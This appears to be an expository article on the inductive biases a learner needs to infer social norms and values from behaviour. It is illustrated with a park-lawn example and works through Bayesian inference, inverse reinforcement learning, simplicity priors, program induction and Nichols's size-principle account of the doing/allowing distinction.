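# Inductive biases for learning human norms and values from behaviour

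## What it means to learn a norm or a value from behaviour

Learning norms and values from behaviour means working out, from what people do, which rules they follow and what they care about. Children and travellers do this, and since about 2000 machine learning researchers have written programs that attempt it. It is difficult because the same behaviour usually fits several explanations. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one explanation over another that fits the data equally well.

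During a week of rain, an observer sees people in a public park walk around a lawn on the gravel. They may be following the rule "never cross the lawn" or the narrower rule "do not cross the lawn when it is wet". Or there may be no rule, and they simply dislike muddy shoes. All three explanations fit what the observer has seen so far. If the rule is "never cross the lawn", people will still walk around it on a dry day, but under the other two explanations they are free to cross. Another week of rain would not help the observer tell whether people avoid the lawn when it is dry, but a dry day would. It would also help to see someone in rubber boots on a wet day. They would have no reason to worry about mud, so a detour would point to a rule.

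### Norms, values and preferences

A norm is a rule, shared by a group, that forbids, requires or permits kinds of action. Social pressure usually keeps such rules in place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), and they need not be written down. A value is something a person or group cares about, such as keeping the grass in good condition or getting home quickly. A preference is one person's ranking of the options available at a given moment, such as gravel over wet turf this morning. Two walkers with the same values can have opposite preferences if only one of them owns boots.

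A habit isn't a norm just because everyone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry describes, a person prefers to follow a social norm on the condition that she believes enough others follow it and enough of them expect her to.

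These distinctions matter to a learner because they lead to different predictions about what people do when nobody is watching. Someone who dislikes mud or cares about the grass will go round an empty park just as she goes round a full one. People who follow a norm only because they fear the park keeper's whistle will cross once he has gone home, but many people follow rules even without enforcement. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red light, to a finishing line, while their stake of 20 money units shrank by one every second. The instructions stated a rule to wait for green, but nobody enforced it and breaking it hurt no one. Between 55 and 70 per cent of participants waited, although they were alone and anonymous and waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned.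 Compliance may be lower for norms that people have to infer, since the experimenters stated this rule explicitly. If people who detour in public cross in private, that is good evidence of a norm that rests on sanctions, but if they detour in private too, they may dislike mud, care about the grass or be following a norm.

A change in desires affects these walkers differently. If the mud-averse walker gets boots, she takes the short cut. Boots make no difference to a walker who follows a norm or one who cares about the grass. The norm-follower may well take the detour even when she is late for a train and minds the delay, while the walker who cares about the grass would cross if she stopped caring. A norm weakens when people's expectations change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of thieves moving in large numbers into a community of honest people. The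 residents stop expecting honesty, and then see no reason to be honest themselves.

People may keep off a lawn because they dislike mud or because a norm forbids walking on it. Their dislike of mud is weak evidence of what a newcomer will do, since her tastes may differ, but a norm applies to her from the day she arrives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this among the defining features of norms: they apply to any relevant agent in equivalent circumstances. The newcomer has to work out that a rule governs the lawn, and then which rule it is. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates this contrast between desires and norms. Each agent has its own reward function, which represents its desires, while a norm is a yes-or-no test, the same for everyone, on an agent's history of actions. New agents learn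 the norms quickly because they assume that most others comply with one shared set.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and sanctions

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all the various forms of evidence about norms and values as choices from a set of options. In a demonstration, a person carries out a whole course of action, such as a walk through the park. Her options were all the routes she could have taken, and the learner has to guess what those were. If she walks around a lawn enclosed by a low fence that the learner overlooked, her detour is not evidence of a norm or value. In a preference comparison, the learner shows her two routes and asks which she likes better, so the options are known, but each answer provides less information than a demonstration.

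Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small grid where a robot must reach a goal near a rug. The reward function has three weights: for avoiding the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. Suppose a person says she prefers a route round the rug to a route over it. Her answer rules out the half of the possible reward functions in which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal because both routes end there. If she instead demonstrates the route round the rug, this also rules out the reward functions in which reaching the goal is bad, because she passed up every path that stopped short of it.

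Unlike compliant behaviour, sanctions such as reprimands, frowns or fines reveal how people respond to a forbidden act. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) told American participants about a diner who left a tray on the table and a pedestrian who dropped crumpled paper in the street. Participants' belief that a norm existed fell when they learned of the act, and rose again when they learned that an onlooker had asked the person to put things right. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had artificial agents learn separately, except that each could see every sanction in its group. Norms emerged among these agents, which each had a module that classified behaviour as approved or disapproved, and a motive to punish as the group did.

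A learner still has to interpret a reprimand. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, invented societies in which an authority punishes an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing". Observers judged punished acts to be more wrong than unpunished ones, but punishment affected their judgments much less when they had read that the authority did not particularly care about justice. It also affected their judgments less when they already had firm views about the act. A learner also cannot infer much from the absence of a reprimand, since some norms carry no sanctions.

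### Bayes' rule

What the observers in that experiment did, roughly, was weigh new evidence against what they already believed. Bayes' rule states how to do this. Start with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the data. Multiply it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Rescale the results so that they add up to one, and each is a posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after the data. With h for a hypothesis, d for the data and the sum running over every hypothesis h′ under consideration:

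P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Suppose the three explanations for the lawn detour start at one third each, and each gives a 90 per cent chance of a detour on a wet day. Observing even a hundred walkers on wet days then leaves the probabilities unchanged, because all three explanations predict each walker's behaviour equally well. Now suppose someone goes round on a dry day. "Never cross" gave that a 90 per cent chance, while the other two gave it, say, 50 per cent, since some people like gravel. The probability of "never cross" rises to 47 per cent, and to 74 per cent after three such walkers. The wet-grass rule and the dislike of mud stay level at 13 per cent each until we observe a case where they predict different behaviour, such as a walker in boots on a wet day.

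### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

Programs usually represent values as a reward function, which scores states or actions by how much an agent wants them. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that collects as much of this reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

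To apply Bayes' rule to reward functions, a learner needs a likelihood: how probable is this action if the person wants such-and-such? That calls for an assumption about the planner, the procedure by which an agent turns a reward function into actions. Perfect rationality is too brittle, because one slip of the foot onto the grass would rule out the true reward function for good. Most work assumes noisy rationality instead, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the reward r that it brings:

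P(action) ∝ exp(β × r(action))

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If going round the lawn has a reward of 2 for a walker, crossing it has a reward of 1, and β is 1, the exponentials are about 7.4 and 2.7, so she goes round 73 per cent of the time. She goes round 95 per cent of the time if β is 3, and half the time if β is 0. These probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the two rewards, so the same 73 per cent could come from a gap of 1 and a β of 1, or from a gap of 0.5 and a β of 2. An impossibility result for irrational agents extends this ambiguity to every kind of planner.

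The same formula underlies much of the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of model outputs, then train the model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard assumption for this method, usually with a single constant β. The paper proposes varying β so that choices that probably reflect a cognitive bias count for less.

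Some researchers doubt that norms have much to do with reward functions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model a person as completing a pattern by doing what someone like her does in a situation like this. They accept that incentives affect conduct, but object that the modeller has to supply the reward numbers from outside and that small shifts in the ordering of those numbers may change the results dramatically. This is a fair objection to explaining norms with reward functions, but a learner that completes patterns still relies on prior assumptions, because it brings to each new case the expectations its culture has given it.

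### Why every learner needs a bias

Even with the planner fixed, behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that if the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person chooses it, that reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly, whatever she actually wanted. More generally, many reward functions imply the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour when actions have different consequences, as in the example of the lawn on a dry day. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant, but an observer in a park can't choose the weather to create those environments.

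The same problem arises when learning rules rather than rewards. Each situation on the lawn can be described by three yes-or-no facts: whether the grass is wet, whether it is a weekend, and whether the keeper is present. This gives eight kinds of situation, and so 2⁸, or 256, possible rules about when crossing is forbidden. Suppose the learner knows that crossing is forbidden in all four wet situations. Sixteen rules remain, and for any given dry situation, eight of them forbid crossing and eight permit it. A learner that began by treating all 256 rules as equally probable therefore still assigns a 50 per cent probability to crossing being forbidden in that situation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a larger example of the same kind, in which 19¹⁶ functions fit the data and split evenly among the 19 possible answers at an unseen point.

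So a learner needs something besides fit to the data to choose between generalisations. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this bias in 1980, defining it as any basis for the choice "other than strict consistency with the observed training instances" (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). The same review warns that a bad bias may be worse than none, because at least one of the generalisations that fit the data is wrong about every new case. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that learning works in practice because real data are far more regular than data drawn evenly from all possibilities. A bias that matches this regularity can then work for many problems.

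Such a bias can be in several places, including the hypothesis space, which is the set of explanations a learner can consider. A learner with no concept of wetness will never learn the wet-grass rule, however long it watches. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) calls this a flat bias because it treats some realities as possible and the rest as impossible. A bias can also be in the prior, which makes an explanation improbable without excluding it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) holds that, for large neural networks, soft constraints like this matter more than hard limits on what a network could represent.

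The likelihood is easier to overlook, but it contains an assumption about how the examples reached the learner, as *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) notes. A learner told that 2 and 8 are examples of a concept covering numbers up to 100 might think of even numbers or powers of two. The model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) favours powers of two. If someone drew the examples at random from the concept, this pair is much more probable under powers of two, because the range contains only a handful of them and fifty even numbers. If the examples came from somewhere else, that advantage would vanish. The noisy-rationality formula is also an assumption about how the examples reached the learner.

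The last source of bias is the search procedure, which is how a learner looks for an explanation and decides when to stop. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, imagines someone who logs her energy levels for a few days, joins the dots with straight lines and extends the outermost lines forever. The resulting prediction that her energy will fall without limit comes from her method of drawing, not from her data. Inverse reinforcement learning has a subtler case. Ng and Russell's original method picked the reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust cite a 2007 proof that this amounts to a particular prior, one that expects most features of the world to carry no reward. Gordon and DesJardins treat the choice of a bias as itself a search problem.

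For norms, one candidate is a bias towards short rules built from simple parts, which would favour "never cross the lawn" over the same rule with a clause about rain. Whether that bias is good depends on whether the norms people hold can be stated briefly, and on how much the bias matters once a learner has as much evidence as people usually get. A practical question is what program induction, which searches for a program that explains the data and usually favours short ones, can add to methods that already learn reward functions from demonstrations and comparisons.

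## Priors that favour short rules built from simple parts

A grammar can make a learner favour short rules without anyone ranking the rules by hand. It supplies basic parts, ways of combining them and a probability for each choice. The probability of a rule is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. A longer rule takes more choices, so it is usually less probable.

Suppose a learner knows that some norm forbids crossing the lawn but does not know when it applies. The learner can generate candidate conditions by tossing a coin. On heads, the condition is complete. On tails, the learner adds one of four features, each with probability 1/4, and tosses again. The features are that the grass is wet, that it is morning, that it is a weekend and that the keeper is present. Three rules then have these prior probabilities:

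- "Never cross" has no condition, so it needs only a head: 1/2.
- "Not when wet" needs a tail, a feature and a head: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16.
- "Not on wet mornings" needs another tail and another feature: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/128.

Before seeing any walkers, the learner gives these rules odds of 64 to 8 to 1. The figure of 1/128 assumes that features go in a fixed order, with "wet" before "morning". The coin can also produce "morning, wet", which means the same thing, and counting both would double the probability to 1/64.

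Each extra feature makes a rule eight times less probable, but that factor depends on the coin's bias and the number of features. If the coin came up heads one time in ten, "never cross" would be about 4.4 times as probable as "not when wet". With a fair coin and twenty features to choose from, it would be 40 times as probable. So a learner that can notice more features of the park gives any particular condition a lower prior probability.

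### The Rational Rules model

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, used a grammar like this to model how people learn categories from examples. Their rules can use "or" as well as "and". Each rule lists alternative definitions of a category, and an object belongs to the category if it has all the features in any one definition.

The grammar consists of production rules, which are instructions for replacing one symbol with others. Starting from a single symbol, one production rule adds a definition and another ends the list of definitions. Within a definition, one adds a feature and another stops. Further production rules choose the feature and its value. The whole sequence of replacements is a derivation, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its n steps:

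P(derivation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each rule in this grammar has exactly one derivation, so this is also the prior probability of the rule.

The toy grammar for the lawn fixed its probabilities in advance. Goodman and colleagues instead treat every setting of the probabilities as equally plausible and average over all of them. The resulting prior still strongly favours short rules. With four features available, a rule that mentions one feature is tens of thousands of times as probable as a rule with two definitions of two features each. Averaging also favours reuse. A rule that mentions one feature twice is about 2.7 times as probable under this prior as an equally long rule that mentions a different feature each time.

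Like noisy rationality, the model allows for lapses. It gives each example a small probability of being an outlier, which the rule does not have to explain. If a rule gets Q examples wrong, its posterior is

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × e^(−bQ)

where e^(−b) is the probability that any one example is an outlier. With b at 3, each violation divides the weight of a rule by about 20. A single person crossing on a dry day would then more than cancel the eightfold head start that "never cross" has over "not when wet".

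Goodman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with nine objects, each with four yes-or-no features. A rule that mentions one feature classifies seven of them correctly, while a rule with two definitions of two features each classifies all nine correctly. When b is 1, the two most probable rules each mention a single feature, and each has a posterior probability of 23 per cent. When b is 6, the longer rule is the most probable at 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the single-feature rule.

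Showing the model the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N. The model therefore starts with short rules that have exceptions and moves to longer, exact rules as the exceptions recur. People seem to do something similar. In a 1993 experiment by McKinley and Nosofsky, participants at first relied on single features that were usually right, then on a more complicated pattern that was always right. The model accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in their judgments early in training and 95 per cent at the end. In the lawn example, this suggests that a learner could treat one person's short cut as a lapse, but should look for a rule about Sundays if people cross every Sunday.

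### Description length and the choice of language

The description length of a rule is the length of its shortest statement in a given language. A prior probability p corresponds to a length of −log₂ p bits, so "never cross" takes 1 bit, "not when wet" takes 4 and "not on wet mornings" takes 7. Each feature adds three bits, one to signal that the condition continues and two to pick out one feature from four. Choosing the rule with the highest posterior is the same as following the minimum description length principle, which minimises the length of the rule plus the number of bits needed to encode the data given the rule.

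Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea from rules to anything a computer can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in a programming language that can express any computation. No procedure can calculate it for every object, so researchers use approximations or smaller languages.

The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B, and write an interpreter for B in A. Anyone with a program in B can now run it in A by putting the interpreter in front. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every object x

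K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The number c is the same for every x, and an interpreter in the other direction gives a matching limit. The complexities of any x in the two languages therefore differ by at most a constant. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) say in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* that this nearly removes the arbitrariness from judgments of simplicity.

The choice of language becomes nearly irrelevant only when there are a lot of data. An interpreter between two languages can easily be thousands of bits long, while the three rules about the lawn are within 6 bits of one another. If one rule gives each detour a 90 per cent chance and its rival gives it 50 per cent, each detour provides about 0.85 bits of evidence, so the learner would need nearly 1,200 detours to overcome a difference of 1,000 bits. Someone working out the customs of an unfamiliar park has perhaps a dozen observations,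 so the choice of language can determine which rule she infers.

One new primitive is enough to show this. Suppose crossing damages the lawn only on wet weekend mornings, when the ground is soft and the park is crowded. With the original four features, the learner has to spell out all three conditions. If "damages the lawn" becomes a fifth feature, the same prohibition needs only one:

| Rule | Prior with four features | Prior with "damages the lawn" added |
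|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Not when wet | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| Not on wet mornings | 1/128 | 1/200 |
| Not on wet weekend mornings | 1/1,024 | 1/20 |

In the original language, "not on wet mornings" is eight times as probable as "not on wet weekend mornings". In the new language, it is a tenth as probable. A learner using the new language would have to see four people go round the lawn on wet weekday mornings before the two rules became equally probable. Both learners have a simplicity prior, but they disagree because only one has a concept of damage.

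Primitives also affect how hard a category is for people to learn. Goodman and colleagues cite an experiment by Kruschke on categories defined over two continuous dimensions. People learn a category much more easily when its boundary lies along one dimension than when the same category is rotated 45 degrees, so that membership depends on both. The two categories are equally simple geometrically, but the rotated one takes a longer rule to state when the primitives are the original dimensions.

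### Library learning

A learner can also acquire primitives. Goodman and colleagues suggest that once people have learned a concept, they can use it as a building block. Someone who knows that a "dax" is a red square might then find it easier to learn that a "blicket" is a fuzzy dax than to learn "fuzzy red square" from scratch.

DreamCoder, a program induction system from 2021, automates this step, which its developers call library learning. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) describes how DreamCoder alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the sleep phase, it trains a neural network to guide later searches and looks for recurring pieces of code in the programs it has found. It then adds pieces to its library to minimise the combined length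 of the library and the programs once they are rewritten to use it.

The same calculation applies to the lawn. In the four-feature language, "wet" and "morning" together take 6 bits every time a rule mentions them. As a single fifth feature, "wet morning" would take about 3.3 bits, which saves 2.7. Storing the definition takes 7 bits, so the new feature shortens the total description once three rules use it. This holds as long as those rules mention few other features, since every feature now takes slightly more bits. "Not on wet mornings" is then as short as "not when wet". Two learners who began with the same grammar could end up with different priors because they had learned different rules.

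Library learning helps only if the rules in a domain share parts. *BabyTheorist* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn explanations from observation alone, has this property by design. Its generator keeps a hidden pool of short programs. For most program lengths, it is equally likely to take a complete program from the pool or to chain shorter ones together. The same sequences therefore recur in simple and complex observations, and a learner that stores them has less to search through. Whether a community's norms share parts to the same degree is an empirical question.

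### Evidence from categories without moral content

Much of the evidence that people favour short rules comes from experiments with artificial categories. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) used drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the shape and number of their nuclei. He measured each category by its Boolean complexity, the number of features mentioned in the shortest formula that picks it out using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "large and dark, or large and pale" has a complexity of 1 because it reduces to "large", whereas "large and dark, or small and pale" has a complexity of 4 because it can't be shortened.

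Feldman tested 41 logically distinct types of category in six families, with between 20 and 57 people for each family. Participants looked at all the members and non-members of a category, which were amoebas, for 10 to 20 seconds and then sorted each one from memory. They made more mistakes on categories with higher complexity, and fewer when the members were the smaller of the two sets. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variance in performance. Complexity also explained the reliable order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found among six categories in 1961. Feldman calculated that the complexities of those categories were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches that order.

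Feldman's participants saw every amoeba before the test, so the experiment measured which rules are easy to learn and remember, not which rule people choose when the examples fit several, as they do for a newcomer to the park. The categories were also all Boolean, and *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) asked how far the result would extend to other kinds of concept. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) partly answered this by finding that description length also predicted how well people learned a range of two-dimensional categories, some highly irregular.

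An experiment by Goodman and colleagues comes closer to the newcomer's problem. They briefly showed 47 undergraduates three to six members of an amoeba species and two non-members, all chosen at random. The amoebas varied in seven features, and the students then classified all 128 possible amoebas, nearly all of which were new to them. Most of their answers fitted rules that mentioned only one or two features. With its settings fixed in advance, the Rational Rules model predicted the answers better than chance in 85 per cent of the 140 runs.

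One student's answers matched a single-feature rule on 97 per cent of the amoebas, even though that rule got one of the five training examples wrong and another rule of the same length fitted all five. Goodman and colleagues think each person settles on one rule, or a few, drawn at random with chances proportional to their posterior probabilities. If so, a group can look undecided about a rule when each member is confident of a different one.

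To find out which primitives people use, Piantadosi and colleagues taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people online. Participants had to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy", which applied to some of the coloured shapes in a set. For each of up to 25 sets, they guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers. The concepts ranged from "circle" to "same shape as a blue object".

The same concept can be long in one language and short in another, so researchers can test languages against each other. "Red or square, but not both" takes four mentions of features if the only connectives are "and", "or" and "not". It takes only two, the same as "red or square", if the language has a primitive for "one or the other but not both". If people find the exclusive version harder to learn, they probably lack that primitive. Piantadosi and colleagues built a Bayesian learner for each candidate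 language, fitted it to people's responses on one sequence of examples and tested it on another.

On the Boolean concepts, the best language had "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". It explained 88 per cent of the variance in individual responses and 60 per cent of the variance in how hard each concept was. Without a simplicity bias, the same language explained 77 per cent of the variance in responses but only 6 per cent in difficulty. A model that classified new shapes by their similarity to earlier ones explained 55 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. This is stronger evidence than Feldman's for a simplicity prior, because participants had to generalise at every step and the two versions of the language differed only in that prior.

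The experiment was less decisive about the primitives. A language whose only connective is "not both" can express every Boolean concept, but it predicted people's responses significantly worse than the best language. The data did not distinguish the best language from one with just "and", "or" and "not". When Piantadosi and colleagues included concepts that need words such as "every" or "there is", the best language explained only 66 per cent of the variance in responses. They chose the concepts by hand, and note that the results concern what is natural to learn, not what people are able to think.

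Counting symbols can also overstate how complex a rule is for people. In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs found that a model that learns programs matched people's generalisations better than two models based on similarity. Their results suggest that people bind variables automatically, without making a rule more complex for them. Binding a variable means letting a symbol stand for whatever fills a certain role, and then referring back to it. Many norms use variables this way, such as "whoever opens the gate must close it", and a prior that penalised the variable would assign these norms a lower probability than people do.

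### Reading programs into other people's actions

In *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018) asked what people expect of the program behind someone else's actions, and in particular whether they expect the shortest one. They used Lightbot, a game in which players write instructions for a robot to switch on all the lights in a world of blocks. Players can store a sequence of moves as a subroutine and call it repeatedly.

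*Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) found that people prefer shorter programs when they solve the puzzles themselves. In a later study with the same game, by Ho and colleagues, 77 participants instead watched animations of a robot solving puzzles and tried to reconstruct its program, earning a bonus for coming close to the original. Many programs produce the same movements, so a participant's choice among them reveals her prior.

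Ho and colleagues compared two priors. One considered only a program's length and made longer programs less probable. The other weighed twelve features of the program's structure, such as the number of subroutines and how deeply they were nested, with weights fitted to part of the human data. They tested the priors by pairing each human program not used for fitting with a randomly sampled program that produced the same movements, then checking whether each prior scored the human program higher. Across five splits of the data, the twelve-feature prior reliably picked out the human programs in every split, while the length prior did not do so in any.

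The length prior failed because people wrote longer programs than the random sampler did. They preferred a short main program that repeatedly called a few long subroutines, with little nesting. Ho and colleagues suggest this may reflect limited working memory, since a planner has to keep the main program in mind but not the stored subroutines. Fitting the length prior to the data would not have helped, because length was its only feature and fitting could change the ranking only by favouring longer programs.

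Despite this result, people may well prefer short programs to rambling ones, while caring about more than length when they choose among the short ones. The random programs all had to be reasonable, meaning that every subroutine contained at least two instructions and ran at least twice. This ruled out infinitely many long-winded programs, which people would presumably have avoided too. A learner that infers norms from behaviour would do better to fit its prior to reconstructions like these than to assume that people expect the shortest rule.

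*Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) also centres on reuse in its model of how people represent the layout of a space. GPT-4 searches a map for repeated fragments and writes a Python program that rebuilds the map from them. The model then ranks candidate programs by a weighted combination of accuracy and description length. A planner built on such a program solves each small fragment exactly and reuses the solution, so its routes are good locally but may be poor overall.

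### Giving the bias to neural networks

A neural network does not automatically learn the human bias from data people have produced. Kumar and colleagues showed this with patterns of red and white tiles on a four-by-four grid. To find out which patterns people expect, they covered one tile at a time and asked participants what colour it should be if a very simple rule had generated the board. Each answer went into the board that the next participant saw, and over many rounds the boards came to reflect what people consider simple. They also trained a network to predict single tiles on these boards and used it to generate a control set with similar statistics.

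People and an artificial agent then had to uncover the red tiles on hidden boards while turning over as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human boards than on the control boards, but the agent did better on the control boards, even though it had trained only on human ones.

Kumar and colleagues then also trained the agent to predict a numerical summary of a description of the board. When people had written the descriptions, the agent improved on the human boards and got worse on the control boards, which is the human pattern. Descriptions that only listed the position of every red tile did not have this effect.

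Programs gave a similar result. DreamCoder wrote programs that drew each board with a movable pen, using a small set of commands such as "move" and "turn left". With library learning on, it could also add functions for recurring shapes, such as a U. Agents that learned to predict summaries from this version did significantly better on human boards than on control boards. With library learning off, the difference was not significant. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder had a library. The agents seem to have become more human-like because the descriptions used abstractions similar to people's own, and short programs in the original commands would probably not have been enough.

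The instruction to imagine a very simple rule probably strengthened the bias in the human boards, so they may not show what people expect without that instruction. The researchers also had to choose the drawing commands by hand. "Move" and "turn" are fairly obvious choices for tiles on a grid, but for norms someone would have to decide whether "harm", "ownership" or "consent" belongs among the starting primitives, or hope that the learner builds them from something simpler.

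## How people settle the scope of a moral rule

A park keeper scolds a child for dropping a crisp packet on the lawn. The child could conclude that nobody may drop litter there, or that nobody may leave litter lying there. Under the second rule, she would also do wrong by walking past a packet that someone else had dropped. Adults seldom spell out which rule they mean. Yet people come to think that many rules, such as those against stealing and breaking promises, forbid doing something but not letting it happen. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing.

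In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that children can learn this distinction from a few ambiguous examples by ordinary statistical reasoning. The main rival explanations appeal to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational rules*, Nichols (2021) develops the statistical account into a broader theory of moral learning. The similarly named Rational Rules model of concept learning gets its preference for short rules from the prior, whereas Nichols's argument relies mainly on the likelihood.

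### The size principle

The account depends on an assumption about where examples come from. Suppose a rule h covers |h| cases, and someone picks an example by choosing one of those cases at random. Each case then has a probability of 1/|h|. If she picks n examples independently, the probabilities multiply, so the likelihood of the whole set is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that the rule covers all of them. If it misses even one, the likelihood is zero. A narrow rule has fewer cases to spread its probability over, so each of them is more probable. This is the size principle: of the rules that fit the examples, the narrowest gains the most support, and its lead grows exponentially with the number of examples.

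*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below 6. Any of her dice could produce these rolls, but a particular sequence of twelve has a probability of (1/6)¹² with the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with the ten-sided one, so it is about 460 times as probable with the six-sided die. If she owns one die of each size and picked at random, the probability that she is rolling the six-sided die rises from 20 per cent to 26 per cent after one roll and 83 per cent after twelve.

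The same calculation applies to litter. If people walk past litter on the lawn as often as they drop it, a rule against both covers twice as many violations as a rule against dropping alone. Each time the keeper scolds someone for dropping litter, the odds in favour of the narrow rule double, so five scoldings multiply them by 32. But the size of a moral rule is harder to determine than the number of sides on a die, because it depends on how often people do each thing. If people walk past litter nine times for every time someone drops it, the broad rule is ten times as large as the narrow one, and a single scolding multiplies the odds by ten.

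### Narrow rules and short rules

A simplicity prior often favours broad rules, because a clause that narrows a rule also makes it longer. In the toy grammar for the lawn, the prior odds of "never cross", "not when wet" and "not on wet mornings" were 64 to 8 to 1. The four features in that grammar define 16 kinds of situation, and the three rules forbid crossing in 16, 8 and 4 of them. Suppose the keeper's reprimands are a random sample of the forbidden situations, and all of them so far have come on wet mornings. Each reprimand then doubles the odds of "not when wet" relative to "never cross", and quadruples those of "not on wet mornings":

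| Reprimands, all on wet mornings | Never cross | Not when wet | Not on wet mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | 1% | 11% | 88% |

The simplicity prior favours "never cross" over "not when wet". Three reprimands make the two rules equally likely, and six make "not when wet" more likely. This happens only because the rule itself determines which examples the learner gets. If someone instead watches walkers during a week of rain, the examples are all wet because of the weather, so "never cross" remains more likely.

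The same tension appears in work on how infants learn sound patterns. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes Frank and Tenenbaum's model of infants who hear three-syllable strings in which the first two syllables match and the last is "di". With eight syllables to choose from, 64 strings fit each pattern, but only 8 fit both. The model therefore selects the combined pattern, even though the combination takes longer to state than either pattern alone.

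### The argument for doing and allowing

Nichols's argument has four premises:

1. The candidate rules are nested. Whatever breaks the rule against doing something also breaks the broader rule against doing it or letting it happen.
2. Nearly all the violations that children hear about are acts.
3. Those violations are a random sample of what the rule forbids.
4. Learners are sensitive to what the sample leaves out.

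If all four are true, a child who decides that the rule covers only acts is reasoning well. She has not heard anyone say that allowing is permitted, but if the rule also covered allowing, it would be a strange coincidence that every example was an act.

Nichols applies the same reasoning to other distinctions. May contrasts a pupil who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion with one who sets off a fire alarm, foreseeing that the noise will make a classmate cry. The harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so a learner whose examples are all intended harms should infer a rule against intended harms only. Rules can also cover only some people. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.

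### What children hear

According to May, everyday experience and a corpus of recorded conversations both suggest that adults often tell a child only what that child should or shouldn't do. Partington and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Wright and Bartsch, which found that young children rarely receive explicit instruction about moral rules, and that most of it is "no!" or "don't!". People usually shout "don't!" at a child who is doing something, so this supports the claim that the examples children receive are acts. It also means that the child has to work out what was wrong with the act.

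Medical Xpress' *The emergence of moral foundations in children's speech* (2024) reports that Aida Ramezani and colleagues searched a larger corpus, made up of 44 collections of transcripts, for words about harm, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity, to trace when they appear in the first six years of life. A count of such words can't show whether an adult was objecting to an act or to a failure to act, and Nichols's argument depends on that distinction.

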